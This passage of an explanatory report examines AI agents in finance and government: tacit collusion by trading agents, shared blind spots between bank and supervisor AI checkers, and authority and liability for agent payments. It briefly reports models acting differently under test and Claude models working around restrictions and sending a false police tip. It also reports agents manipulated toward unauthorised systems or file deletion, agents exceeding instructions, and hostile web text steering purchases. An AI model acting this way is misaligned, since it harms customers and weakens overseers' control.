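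This plan is harder to sustain than a high price for chargers. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the bubble is large, each speculator would rather sell before the others than keep to the plan. If the bubble never grows, the others have little to take away from a speculator who abandons the plan. The agents in the simulation overcame both obstacles with more elaborate price triggers, again without communicating. They settled on creating bubbles when trend followers reacted strongly to price changes.

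Each result depends on particular conditions:

| What the agents learned | Who paid for it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| To keep prices high | Customers | Few sellers, visible prices, long training or a language model |
| To hold back, using price triggers | Investors who ignore news, such as small investors who bet that price moves will reverse | Little noise, and many such investors |
| To hold back, through biased learning | Noise traders | A lot of noise, and an algorithm that gives up on unlucky actions |
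| To create and exploit bubbles | Trend followers | A few informed speculators with planning modules, strong trend following, and limits on traders who would bet against the bubble |

Goldstein argues that such results carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because the algorithms can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That may be true of a Q-learning table, but some language models have behaved differently when they detected signs of a test. The simulated market can also differ from a real one even if the algorithm is identical. For example, real trend followers could notice that they keep losing money and stop.

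### Asymmetric understanding

People could protect themselves more easily if they understood how the agents traded, but Brunnermeier argued at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2026 that they may not be able to. Brunnermeier uses the term "asymmetric understanding" for the imbalance in which agents can anticipate people but people can't anticipate the agents. In ordinary asymmetric information, one side knows a fact that the other doesn't, such as a company's unpublished profits, but both understand what profits are.

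The argument has four steps:

1. AI agents learn how people think and react from the vast amount that people have written.
2. An agent's own decision rule comes from training, and nobody can put it into human terms.
3. The agent adapts, so people can't simply rely on its past behaviour.
4. People therefore misread the agent, and can't tell whether it is colluding.

Brunnermeier uses aspirin to show why the third step matters. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and the explanation didn't change how they prescribed it. They could rely on its effects because aspirin doesn't respond strategically to being studied.

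The argument depends most on its second step, which Brunnermeier states in two ways. Brunnermeier claims in the introduction that people can't interpret the agent's rule "even in principle", but the fuller argument requires only that nobody has an adequate explanation in practice. The main example supports this weaker version. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators took for a mistake. They later worked out why it was good, and Brunnermeier accepts that the asymmetry then disappeared.

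The collusion studies also count against the stronger claim that no explanation exists. Dou and colleagues examined their trading agents and found a strategy that takes two sentences to describe. But they had built the agents, could see their tables, and could rerun the market as often as they liked. A trader who sees only prices can do none of this, and a language model's written reasoning may mislead, as Lee and Park found. It is therefore more plausible that an explanation will come too late, or reach only the agent's owner, than that none exists.

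Raghuram Rajan responds in *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”* that people will have AI too, so the contest may be between two sides that both use it. He adds that human traders are also hard to explain, and that finance already deals with this by demanding collateral and limiting borrowing. A lender needn't understand a borrower's strategy if the collateral covers the loan. These measures help protect lenders against default, but they do little for a pension fund that pays a bit too much on every trade because other traders' agents are colluding.

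Brunnermeier presents all this as an extreme scenario and thinks that the benefits of AI probably outweigh its risks.

### Why collusion might not last

Training time is the most obvious obstacle. An agent that needs 500,000 rounds to learn would take nearly 1,400 years if it set one price a day, or about a year if it set one a minute. But firms can train agents in a simulation first, and language models seem to need far fewer rounds.

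Differences between sellers also make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly used nearly identical agents in very simple markets. In its model, collusion is harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. In the charger example, an agent with a *δ* of 0.5 will cut its price even if the other agent would have stayed at £10 forever. A shop that is short of cash may well give its agent a target that puts this little weight on future profit.

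More sellers have a similar effect. With five shops at £10, each earns £80 a day but could still earn £300 by cutting to £9, so *δ* has to be above 0.92 instead of 0.67. A new shop that charges £8 would take every customer until the others followed. Opening a shop that sells chargers is easy, but starting a firm that needs a trading licence, fast connections and expensive data is much harder.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models would compete harder. An improved learning algorithm shouldn't give up on a good trade after one unlucky day, which would remove the collusion due to "artificial stupidity". But it might then be capable enough to learn to collude through price triggers. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, language models coordinated less well than the simpler algorithms. However, coordination in that experiment could protect investors, so the result doesn't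 show that language models would compete harder as sellers.

The best evidence of algorithmic collusion in a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues studied stations that adopted pricing software from about 2017. The 2020 version of the study found that where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% when both adopted the software but didn't rise when only one did. This fits tacit collusion, but the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the software, and the software was much simpler than today's agents. The result suggests that algorithmic collusion can happen outside the laboratory, but it doesn't establish how common it is.

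### What the law can do without an agreement

US competition law bans agreements that restrain trade. British and EU law also covers looser coordination, but a firm may generally watch its competitors' public prices and respond to them. Goldstein explains that regulators look for communication or intent because people have trouble colluding without either. If agents can easily collude without either, the legal test will miss their collusion.

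Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, defends the existing line by asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and courts would take it seriously. But customers who pay £10 for a charger instead of £7 lose £3 whether or not the pricing is called collusion.

The case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to American landlords, shows how far current law can reach. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, the software would have to stop using competitors' current private data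 to recommend rents, and RealPage could train its models only on data at least a year old. The authorities had a case because landlords had chosen to share information, and they would have had a much weaker one if each landlord's agent had only read the rents advertised on public websites.

Market-abuse law may reach further, because regulators in Britain and the EU can act, without proving intent, against trading that gives misleading signals or pushes a price to an artificial level. The planned bubble might qualify, but the speculators could argue in their defence that they started buying because of real good news. Traders who merely hold back send no false signal, and no rule requires anyone to trade as much as possible.

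Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for outcomes and having them prove that they didn't collude. But it is hard to decide which outcomes are suspicious. A £10 charger is expensive if it costs the shop £6, but not if it costs £9. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law instead prohibit certain kinds of pricing algorithm, which authorities could identify by testing. An authority could put a shop's agent in a simulated market, cut a competitor's price and see how the agent responds. The response has to be interpreted carefully, because shops also match a competitor's lower price in healthy competition. The warning sign is an agent that cuts its price further than short-term profit justifies, then raises it again once the competitor has given in.

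Changing the market may be easier than proving collusion. Brunnermeier proposes separate markets for AI and human traders, as well as less detailed public data and trading at random intervals so that agents can't quickly tell which of them has stopped colluding. If the charger shops could see each other's prices only once a week, a price cut would bring in an extra £700 before the other shop matched it, and two weeks of lower profits would cancel out that gain. But hiding prices makes it harder for customers to find the cheaper shop.

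### When collusion threatens the whole system

If two shops sell 100 chargers a day at £10 instead of £7, customers lose £300 a day and the shops gain it, which economists call a transfer. There is also a real loss if some people who would have bought a charger at £7 go without. Competition authorities have good reason to stop this, but it isn't systemic risk, because the harm doesn't spread beyond the shops and their customers.

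Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England discussed how AI models could threaten financial stability in a speech in Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warnings of a more serious risk in financial markets, that trading agents could collude in ways that evade detection, and that firms' heads of trading would be held responsible. According to Jakubowski, Hall's November 2026 warning about volatility and liquidity, mentioned earlier, also covered collusive behaviour.

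Collusion can affect the wider system by making it more expensive to trade. Suppose dealers' agents normally buy a share at £99.95 and sell it at £100.05, and learn to widen this to £99.80 and £100.20. An investor who buys and later sells 1,000 shares then pays £400 instead of £100. On a quiet day, the extra £300 just moves from the investor to the dealers. But if many funds have to sell on the same day, the wider gap lowers the price they all receive, which can force further sales.

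Borrowed money can also turn a planned bubble into a systemic problem. A fund that paid £118 for a share, £106 of it borrowed, loses two-thirds of its own money when the price returns to £110. If it then has to sell, the price can drop below £110 and hurt investors who never joined the bubble. If the trend followers had used only their own money, they would have lost the same £8 per share, but nobody could have forced them to sell.

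The Bank of England has no public record of agents causing such a crisis. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, it wrote that the risks from advanced AI were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly. Its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The lack of data on agents' trades would make it hard for supervisors to tell collusion from ordinary market losses.

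## AI in compliance, supervision and public administration

Supervisors can't see most of what agents do in markets, but they regularly receive documents from the firms they regulate. Firms increasingly use AI to help write those documents, and authorities have begun to use it to read them. A mistake can then pass from one AI system to another, as the wrong quantity did in the olive oil order, except that here the second system is supposed to check the first.

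### AI on both sides of a filing

Banks must confirm their customers' identities, watch accounts for signs of money laundering (disguising where criminal money came from) and report anything suspicious to the authorities. According to the Financial Stability Board's consultation of June 2026, AI now verifies identity documents, finds hidden links between transactions and helps investigators write up their cases. Some large asset managers use it to check that their marketing material follows the rules, and some exchanges use it to look for market abuse.

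One large international bank in the consultation has an agent that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to block them. The bank's fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and it contributed to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. The case study doesn't separate the agent's contribution from the effect of the bank's other defences. A digital bank uses software to examine the background of the photos customers take to prove their identity. If several supposedly unrelated customers took their photos in the same room, one criminal may control all their accounts.

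Authorities use AI too. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, uses a tool called Heimdall to read the questionnaires banks submit about candidates for senior posts, and another called Athena to search and compare supervisory documents. In September 2025 the British government said it had recovered £480 million lost to fraud in the year to April, partly by using AI and matching records across departments.

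AI could help supervisors find many more errors. Suppose an authority receives 2,000 filings a month, of which 20 contain serious errors, and its staff have time to read 200. If they choose filings at random and catch every error they see, they will find two of the 20 on average. An AI system that reads all 2,000 and misses 10% of the faulty filings will find 18.

Refusing to use AI therefore has drawbacks. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association of financial firms, and Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, both accept this, though they disagree about much else. The IIF's *Response to Consultation* adds that rules slowing firms' use of AI give an advantage to criminals, who don't follow those rules.

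### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose a bank's AI system misses 10% of the errors in its filings, and the supervisor's system also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If the two systems have the same blind spots, 10% do. In general,

share that gets past both = *m* × *q*

where *m* is the share of errors that the bank's system misses, and *q* is the share of those missed errors that the supervisor's system misses as well.

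| Share of the bank's missed errors that the supervisor also misses (*q*) | Errors that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (unrelated blind spots) | 10 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 100% (identical blind spots) | 100 |

More accurate models may not make up for the similarity between the two systems. If both improve until they miss only 5% of errors, but they miss the same ones, 50 errors in 1,000 get past both, five times as many as with two less accurate systems whose misses are unrelated. As noted earlier, models from different companies often give the same wrong answers to general test questions, but nobody appears to have measured *q* for a bank and its supervisor.

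The usual ways of spotting missed errors also fail when the blind spots match. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults remain in a program from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. If a filing contains 100 errors and two unrelated checkers find 90 each, they will have about 81 in common. The estimated total is

90 × 90 / 81 = 100

and since the checkers have found 99 different errors between them, the method correctly suggests that one is still missing. If the checkers have identical blind spots, they find the same 90 errors. The estimate becomes 90 × 90 / 90 = 90, which suggests that nothing is missing when ten errors are. Darius and colleagues likewise warn that agreement among models may reflect a shared design, training data and criteria rather than the truth.

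A more reliable test is to plant known errors in some filings and count how many both systems miss. This test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so people still need to read some real filings themselves.

The IIF reports that 81% of the financial firms in its latest survey used AI in the first half of 2026 to automate or support the governance of their AI models. It argues that AI checkers can be more consistent than people, especially in low-risk work where important events are rare. This is plausible, since people who watch for rare events tend to stop paying attention.

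### How one misreading can spread across firms

American banks have to report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day. Suppose a company that sells compliance software to 300 banks installs a new model that applies the limit to each deposit separately. None of the 300 banks would then report a customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon.

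If a clerk at one bank made the same mistake, the supervisor would have a good chance of noticing it. If each bank normally files 100 reports a month, 15 of them about split deposits, the clerk's bank drops to 85 while the others stay at 100. When all 300 banks drop to 85, none looks unusual. The supervisor might notice the fall over time, but could attribute it to people using less cash. And if the supervisor's own AI system interprets the rule the same way, it will find nothing wrong even when it examines the banks' records.

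Shared software also has an advantage, because once somebody finds the misreading, the software company can correct it everywhere with one update. That is much quicker than retraining clerks at 300 banks, though the banks would still have to file the missing reports.

The deposit rule is also an easy case, because ordinary software can add up a day's deposits without a language model. Regulators could publish sample customers with the right answers, and software companies could test each update on them before releasing it. Such testing is harder for rules with no exact threshold, such as the duty to report "suspicious" behaviour, and these are the rules firms most want AI to help with.

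Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a repeated misreading can do, although it used a simple calculation rather than a language model. From 2015, the government checked people's past benefit claims by spreading their annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was out of work in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they rightly claimed benefits. The government then demanded repayment. A court later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, quoted by Darius and colleagues, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Because Australian officials chose the method and kept using it despite warnings, Robodebt is not evidence of how often AI misreads rules.

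### Two real errors that reached public bodies

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government, under a contract worth about A$440,000, on the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the report said its recommendations still stood.

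The direct harm was small: part of a fee, some embarrassment and the time it took to correct the report. There is no sign that any jobseeker lost money because of the false references. But the report passed both Deloitte's checks and the department's, and the person who caught the problem had independent knowledge of the subject.

In the other case, an AI system acted on its own. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. Detecting and reporting the tip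 took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Nothing spread from one agent to another, so this wasn't a systemic failure. The two-month delay is more worrying than the tip itself, because an authority that used AI to sort tips could have acted on many false ones in that time.

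### A scenario in which welfare agents create a social score

Real errors of this kind have so far stayed in one place. In December 2025 Darius and colleagues, who work at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, described how an error might spread through a welfare system in which both authorities and citizens use agents. This is a scenario, not an event. They knew of no welfare authority that used such a network of agents, and they don't claim that their scenario will inevitably come true. It has six stages:

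1. A citizen's agent applies for a benefit. The authority's agent rates the applicant as a high fraud risk, partly because of their postcode. The law may forbid the use of ethnicity, but a postcode can act as a substitute for it.
2. The rating passes to other authorities, such as the tax office and the employment service. Their agents receive the words "high risk" without the data or reasons behind them, and store the label as a fact, like the applicant's age.
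3. The agents use similar data and scoring methods, so their own ratings tend to agree. Each agent treats the others' ratings as confirmation.
4. The applicant faces more document requests, slower payments and perhaps home inspections, while people with a "low risk" label get through quickly.
5. People with a bad label claim less in order to avoid trouble. The agents read the drop in claims as a drop in need, and budgets shrink.
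6. Citizens stop trusting the authorities, and some withdraw from the system or have their agents do so.

By the third stage, the label works as a general score of the person's trustworthiness, although no authority set out to create one.

The third stage could have a large effect. If 2% of applicants commit fraud, the odds that a given applicant is a fraudster are 1 to 49. A piece of evidence that is five times as common among fraudsters as among honest applicants raises the odds to 5 to 49, or a probability of about 9%. If three agents each count that evidence as if it were new, the odds become 125 to 49, or about 72%. An applicant who is probably honest then looks like a probable fraudster, although the authorities have learned nothing more.

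Extra checks can also seem to confirm a false rating. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 claims, 2% of them irregular. If inspectors check 10% of claims in one neighbourhood and 50% in the other, they find 20 irregular claims in the first and 100 in the second. A model that learns from these findings, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate the second neighbourhood as five times as risky and assign even more inspections there.

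Parts of the scenario have happened in simpler systems. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, combined records from several authorities to produce risk reports. The government used it only in poor neighbourhoods and didn't tell the people it flagged. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. But the government had designed SyRI to rate people, so the case doesn't show that such a score could arise without anyone designing it.

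European law would also be an obstacle. Data protection rules limit what authorities can share, and since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting. An authority that knowingly used a housing rating to decide a tax matter would be taking a serious legal risk. The ban would be harder to enforce if the score existed only as a pattern across many agents, each with a lawful purpose.

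Darius and colleagues doubt that individual appeals could correct such a system, because each authority would cite the others' ratings. They put more hope in organised public pressure, like the Dutch campaign against SyRI. As a technical safeguard, every rating could include its source, date and reasons, so that an agent could recognise a copy and authorities could withdraw a mistaken rating everywhere.

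### What "systemic risk" means in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but in a different sense from financial regulators. In the Act, a systemic risk comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

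The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must then test the model, including against deliberate attacks. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Systemic risk in finance depends on how firms are connected, whereas the AI Act's concept of it starts from what a single model can do. A very large model can therefore fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules before anyone has built a product on it. The small model that misread the deposit rule at 300 banks probably wouldn't fall under them, even though its error was far more likely to disrupt the authorities' work.

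The two meanings overlap. Because the definition includes a model's reach, a developer whose large model serves thousands of banks should consider what would happen if the model failed at all of them. Interaction between different developers' models is harder to fit into the definition. If one company's model writes filings and another's reads them, each developer can test its own model thoroughly without learning whether both models miss the same errors.

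### The FSB's 12 sound practices

Rules that apply to firms individually have a similar gap. Each of the 300 banks could have tested its compliance software, found a low error rate and kept good records, yet the same reports would still be missing at all of them.

The Financial Stability Board published its draft practices on 10 June 2026 and accepted comments until 22 July. It describes them as a "menu" and says they are not an international standard. Large, complex and well-connected firms may need to do more than small ones.

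| Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | Have the board align the use of AI with the firm's strategy and appetite for risk |
| 2. Governance | Decide who is responsible for what |
| 3. Risk management | Include AI in existing risk procedures and document its use |
| 4. Adaptability | Update skills and procedures as AI changes |
| 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and how risky each use is |
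| 6. Selection | Choose models that suit the task and its risks |
| 7. Data | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability | Understand how systems reach their results, or add other controls |
| 9. Performance | Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the risk and the system's autonomy |
| 11. Cybersecurity | Prepare for attacks that use AI or target it |
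| 12. Outside suppliers | Manage dependence on suppliers and plan for their failure |

These practices can catch many faults inside a firm. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they weren't allowed to use. One agent tried to delete data files. However, no bank can discover on its own that 299 others have made the same mistake as it has.

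Better Markets' main objection in its *Response to Consultation* is that no single firm can see correlated behaviour or interaction between firms' agents, so practices for individual firms are necessary but not sufficient. It wants supervisors to monitor how many firms rely on the same models, data and strategies. It also worries that firms will choose only the listed practices they already follow, and asks the FSB to revise the practices at least every 18 to 24 months.

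The group's main point is stronger than the evidence it cites, an October 2025 cryptocurrency crash that led to about $19.3 billion of forced sales. Exchanges used fixed rules to close the positions of traders who had borrowed too much, so the crash is better evidence about borrowed money and automatic selling than about AI.

Most of the industry's replies took the opposite view. The GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms active in global markets, asked regulators not to turn the practices and case studies into detailed requirements. The IIF objected that, for the staffing reasons given earlier, firms that run agents on a large scale can't realistically return to manual work if a supplier fails. It prefers plans for switching to another supplier.

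The IIF's 2026 survey also provides some of the best evidence that firms can't manage shared errors alone. More than half of firms couldn't check the models they bought as thoroughly as those they built. Most had limited information about a supplier's model design, training data and updates, and suppliers often added AI features without telling their customers. These firms can't easily tell whether two of their checks depend on the same model.

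Ramasamy, an individual respondent, noted in *Response to Consultation* that the draft mentioned unexpected interaction between agents only briefly, and asked for more attention to the point where one agent passes work to another.

The FSB published the final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, it still has 12 voluntary practices, with more on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. All 12 are still for individual firms to carry out. The law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), so they may carry more weight than "voluntary" suggests.

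The FSB's separate work on sector-wide monitoring is less advanced. Its October 2025 report found that many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI-related vulnerabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

### Whether existing rules are enough

Banks already have to file accurate reports, protect customers' data and keep their services running, whether they use AI or not. The IIF concludes that AI in finance is already strictly regulated. On this view, separate AI rules would mostly repeat existing duties, and where they differed, firms would spend time working out which to follow. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

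The IIF says that supervisors' tests increasingly involve extreme and unlikely events. Preparing for them, it says, takes money and attention away from basic work, such as fixing known software flaws, that prevents the incidents firms are most likely to face.

The argument is strong for errors that one firm can find and correct, but weaker for the 300 banks. Each bank could have broken the rule while taking reasonable care, and a supervisor can't penalise an error it hasn't noticed. Existing guidance also has gaps. Better Markets points out that when American bank regulators revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, they left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks' other legal duties still apply to those systems, but examiners have less guidance to test the systems against.

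Supervisors could do a good deal about shared errors without new laws, because an error that affects every firm is easy to find by sampling. If a misreading affects 5% of all filings, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected filing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A few people could read 60 filings a month alongside the AI system that reads the rest. They would need to check the filings against the banks' original records and know the rule well enough to avoid the same mistake. Supervisors would therefore need to keep some staff who still do this work themselves. DIGIT lists the loss of such skills among the risks in the FSB's final report.

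## Authority, identity and liability when an agent acts for someone

A bank that receives a payment instruction from an AI agent may not know who made the agent or whether the account holder wanted the payment, whereas a supervisor who receives a faulty filing knows which bank sent it.

### Three questions about one payment

Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay £900 in rent from a tenant's account. Before paying, the bank needs to know which agent is asking, whom it is acting for, and whether that person has permitted this payment. The bank can get any one of these wrong even if it gets the other two right.

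| What the bank got wrong | What had happened | What the bank got right |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent it was | The tenant's agent had passed the job to another company's agent, which logged in under the first one's name | The request came on the tenant's behalf, and the tenant did want to pay £900 |
| Whom it was acting for | The company that runs the agent had linked the tenant's account to a flatmate's profile by mistake | The bank recognised the agent, and the flatmate had told it to pay £900 |
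| Whether that person had permitted the payment | The tenant had told the agent to pay only after the landlord repaired the boiler | The bank recognised the agent, and it was acting for the tenant |

A password settles none of this, because it shows only that whoever is logging in knows it. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large American banks had found agents they hadn't vetted inside customers' accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), an Axios reporter explained that customers had often given an agent their username and password. Some agents had reportedly gone beyond their instructions, though *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) cautions that nobody had verified the most alarming claims.

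Michael Barr confirmed part of this in the November speech on bank runs described earlier. Major banks couldn't verify some agents' authority or confirm that the agents' actions matched customers' instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that Barr gave no count of agents or accounts. The agents' attempts may not have led to completed transfers, and customers may have given permission that the banks couldn't confirm. The speech is therefore good evidence of a gap in banks' checks, but not of how much money customers have lost through it.

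Barr called for explicit consent to specific actions, rather than to an agent's access in general. He was giving his own views in the speech and did not introduce a new rule.

Many banks have responded by restricting outside agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Schwab have all done so since mid-October, Beliūnas reports. Citi still lets some open banking companies read customers' account information, but it doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

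The security concern is real, but banks also have a commercial reason to block agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

### How a signed mandate works

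A signed mandate lets a bank check an agent's authority without the user having to give the agent a password. The user's phone holds a secret key and uses it to add a digital signature to the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed the mandate and that nobody has changed it since.

1. The tenant sets the limits: at most £900 a month, only to the landlord's account, until June. The phone displays them, the tenant confirms with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the mandate, which also names the agent.
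2. When the rent is due, the agent sends the bank the mandate and a payment request, which it signs with a key of its own.
3. The bank checks both signatures and whether the tenant has cancelled the mandate. It then compares the amount, the payee and the date with the limits. Ordinary software can do all this, so hostile text can't talk the bank's check into accepting a payment.
4. The bank keeps the mandate, the request and the result, so that it can show in a dispute what the tenant signed.

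The agent's signature identifies the agent, and the tenant's signature shows whom it acts for. The limits show what the tenant permitted, but a bank can check only some of them. It can check that a £900 payment is within a £900 limit, but it can't check a condition such as whether the boiler works.

The mandate may also be wrong from the start. If the agent's model writes the mandate from what the tenant says, it could leave out the boiler, and a tenant in a hurry might sign anyway. The signature would then be strong evidence against the tenant, even though the agent made the mistake.

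### What payment protocols prove

Google launched the AP2 protocol in September 2025. If the user is present for a purchase, they see and sign the final basket and price. Otherwise, the agent relies on a mandate the user signed beforehand, such as permission to buy two concert tickets for up to £150 as soon as they go on sale. AP2 can also signal to the card network and the bank that an agent took part, so that they can apply different fraud checks.

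Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect, in a pilot since April 2026, gives companies that run agents one place to register, pass checks and obtain tokens, according to Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. A token stands in for the card number. The network can restrict the token, for example to one agent, so a thief can do much less with it than with the card number.

Neither system proves that a purchase matched what the user wanted, so both protect users better against strangers spending their money than against bad purchases by their own agents. Suppose someone asks for a refundable flight under £300, and the agent buys a non-refundable one for £280. If the mandate covered only the price and the route, every signature would be valid and every check would succeed, even if hostile text on a travel website had steered the agent to that flight.

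By default, purchases by agents fall under the rules for cards used online, and liability does not shift away from the shop, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). Under those rules, the shop often bears the cost of a fraudulent purchase. Visa, Mastercard and Google are writing their own standards for authentication and disputes before regulators do, so private contracts may settle many questions about identity and liability first.

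### Asking the user to approve every action

An agent can simply ask whether the user wants a payment. Albu reports that Bank of America's view is that a human should approve any money leaving an account. This would have let the user reject the non-refundable flight, provided they read the request.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is wrong. A user who spends 30 seconds checking each request will find a wrong one every 50 days on average, after more than eight hours of checking. If the average mistake costs £15, checking saves the user about £1.80 an hour, so a user who stops reading the requests isn't being careless.

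Evidence from other software suggests that people stop reading permission requests. In a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants attended to the permissions an Android app requested when they installed it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That rate shows how rarely a request gives users a reason to say no, but not that they weren't reading, since most of the requests were probably fine.

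Asking the user for approval less often would help. The agent could pay known bills within a mandate and ask only about new payees, large amounts and irreversible payments. The user might then see two requests a week and have time to read them. The bank's own app should write each request from the payment instruction, because a compromised agent could describe a transfer to a fraudster as a rent payment. British and EU rules already require the user's confirmation of most online payments to be tied to a particular amount and payee.

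Better Markets warns that review is useless when a person has to veto a decision faster than they can read it. That is true of trading, but a rent payment can usually wait until the user has time to review it. A more important limit here is that users see only their own requests. A saver asked to approve moving their savings out of a bank can check the amount and the destination, but can't see that 200,000 other savers have received the same request.

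### Who bears the loss

In law, an agent is a person or organisation with authority to act for someone else and a duty to act in their interest. Software can't owe a duty, and Better Markets quotes the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's view that an AI system "lacks capacity" to be an agent in this sense. Any loss an AI agent causes therefore has to fall on the user, the company that developed the agent, the company that supplied its model, or the bank.

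The main US law on consumer bank transfers and debit cards is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which regulators apply through Regulation E. If a thief uses a stolen debit card, the bank must refund all but $50 of the loss, or all but up to $500 if the customer is slow to report the theft. But according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, when a customer gives someone the means to make payments, the law presumes that those payments are authorised until the customer tells the bank that the permission has ended. This holds even if the payments go beyond what the customer intended. Goodwin considers the rule largely settled, whether the customer gave access to a person or to software.

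Others are less sure. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, says it is unclear how the existing rules apply to agents. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, found no federal rule or guidance on whether an agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds.

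The table gives the most likely answers for consumers.

| What happened | American bank account | British bank account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password, and no agent was involved | The bank pays most of the loss if the customer reports it in time | The bank pays all but £35 at most, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The customer's agent exceeded its instructions | The customer pays | It depends on whether the customer's general permission counts as consent to this payment |
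| A hacker took control of the agent | Open to dispute | It depends on whether sharing the login was grossly negligent |
| A fraudster tricked the agent into paying | Probably the customer pays | Unclear |

British rules don't make clear whether a bank must reimburse a customer when a fraudster deceives the customer's agent. Under a scheme introduced in October 2024, banks must reimburse a customer for up to £85,000 when a fraudster deceives the customer into sending money to another British account. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived a person, so if only the agent read a false invoice, a bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer. EU law on unauthorised payments resembles the British rules, but the limit on the customer's share of the loss is €50 instead of £35. Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer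 crisis* (2025) makes the general point that lawmakers didn't design any of these rules for agents.

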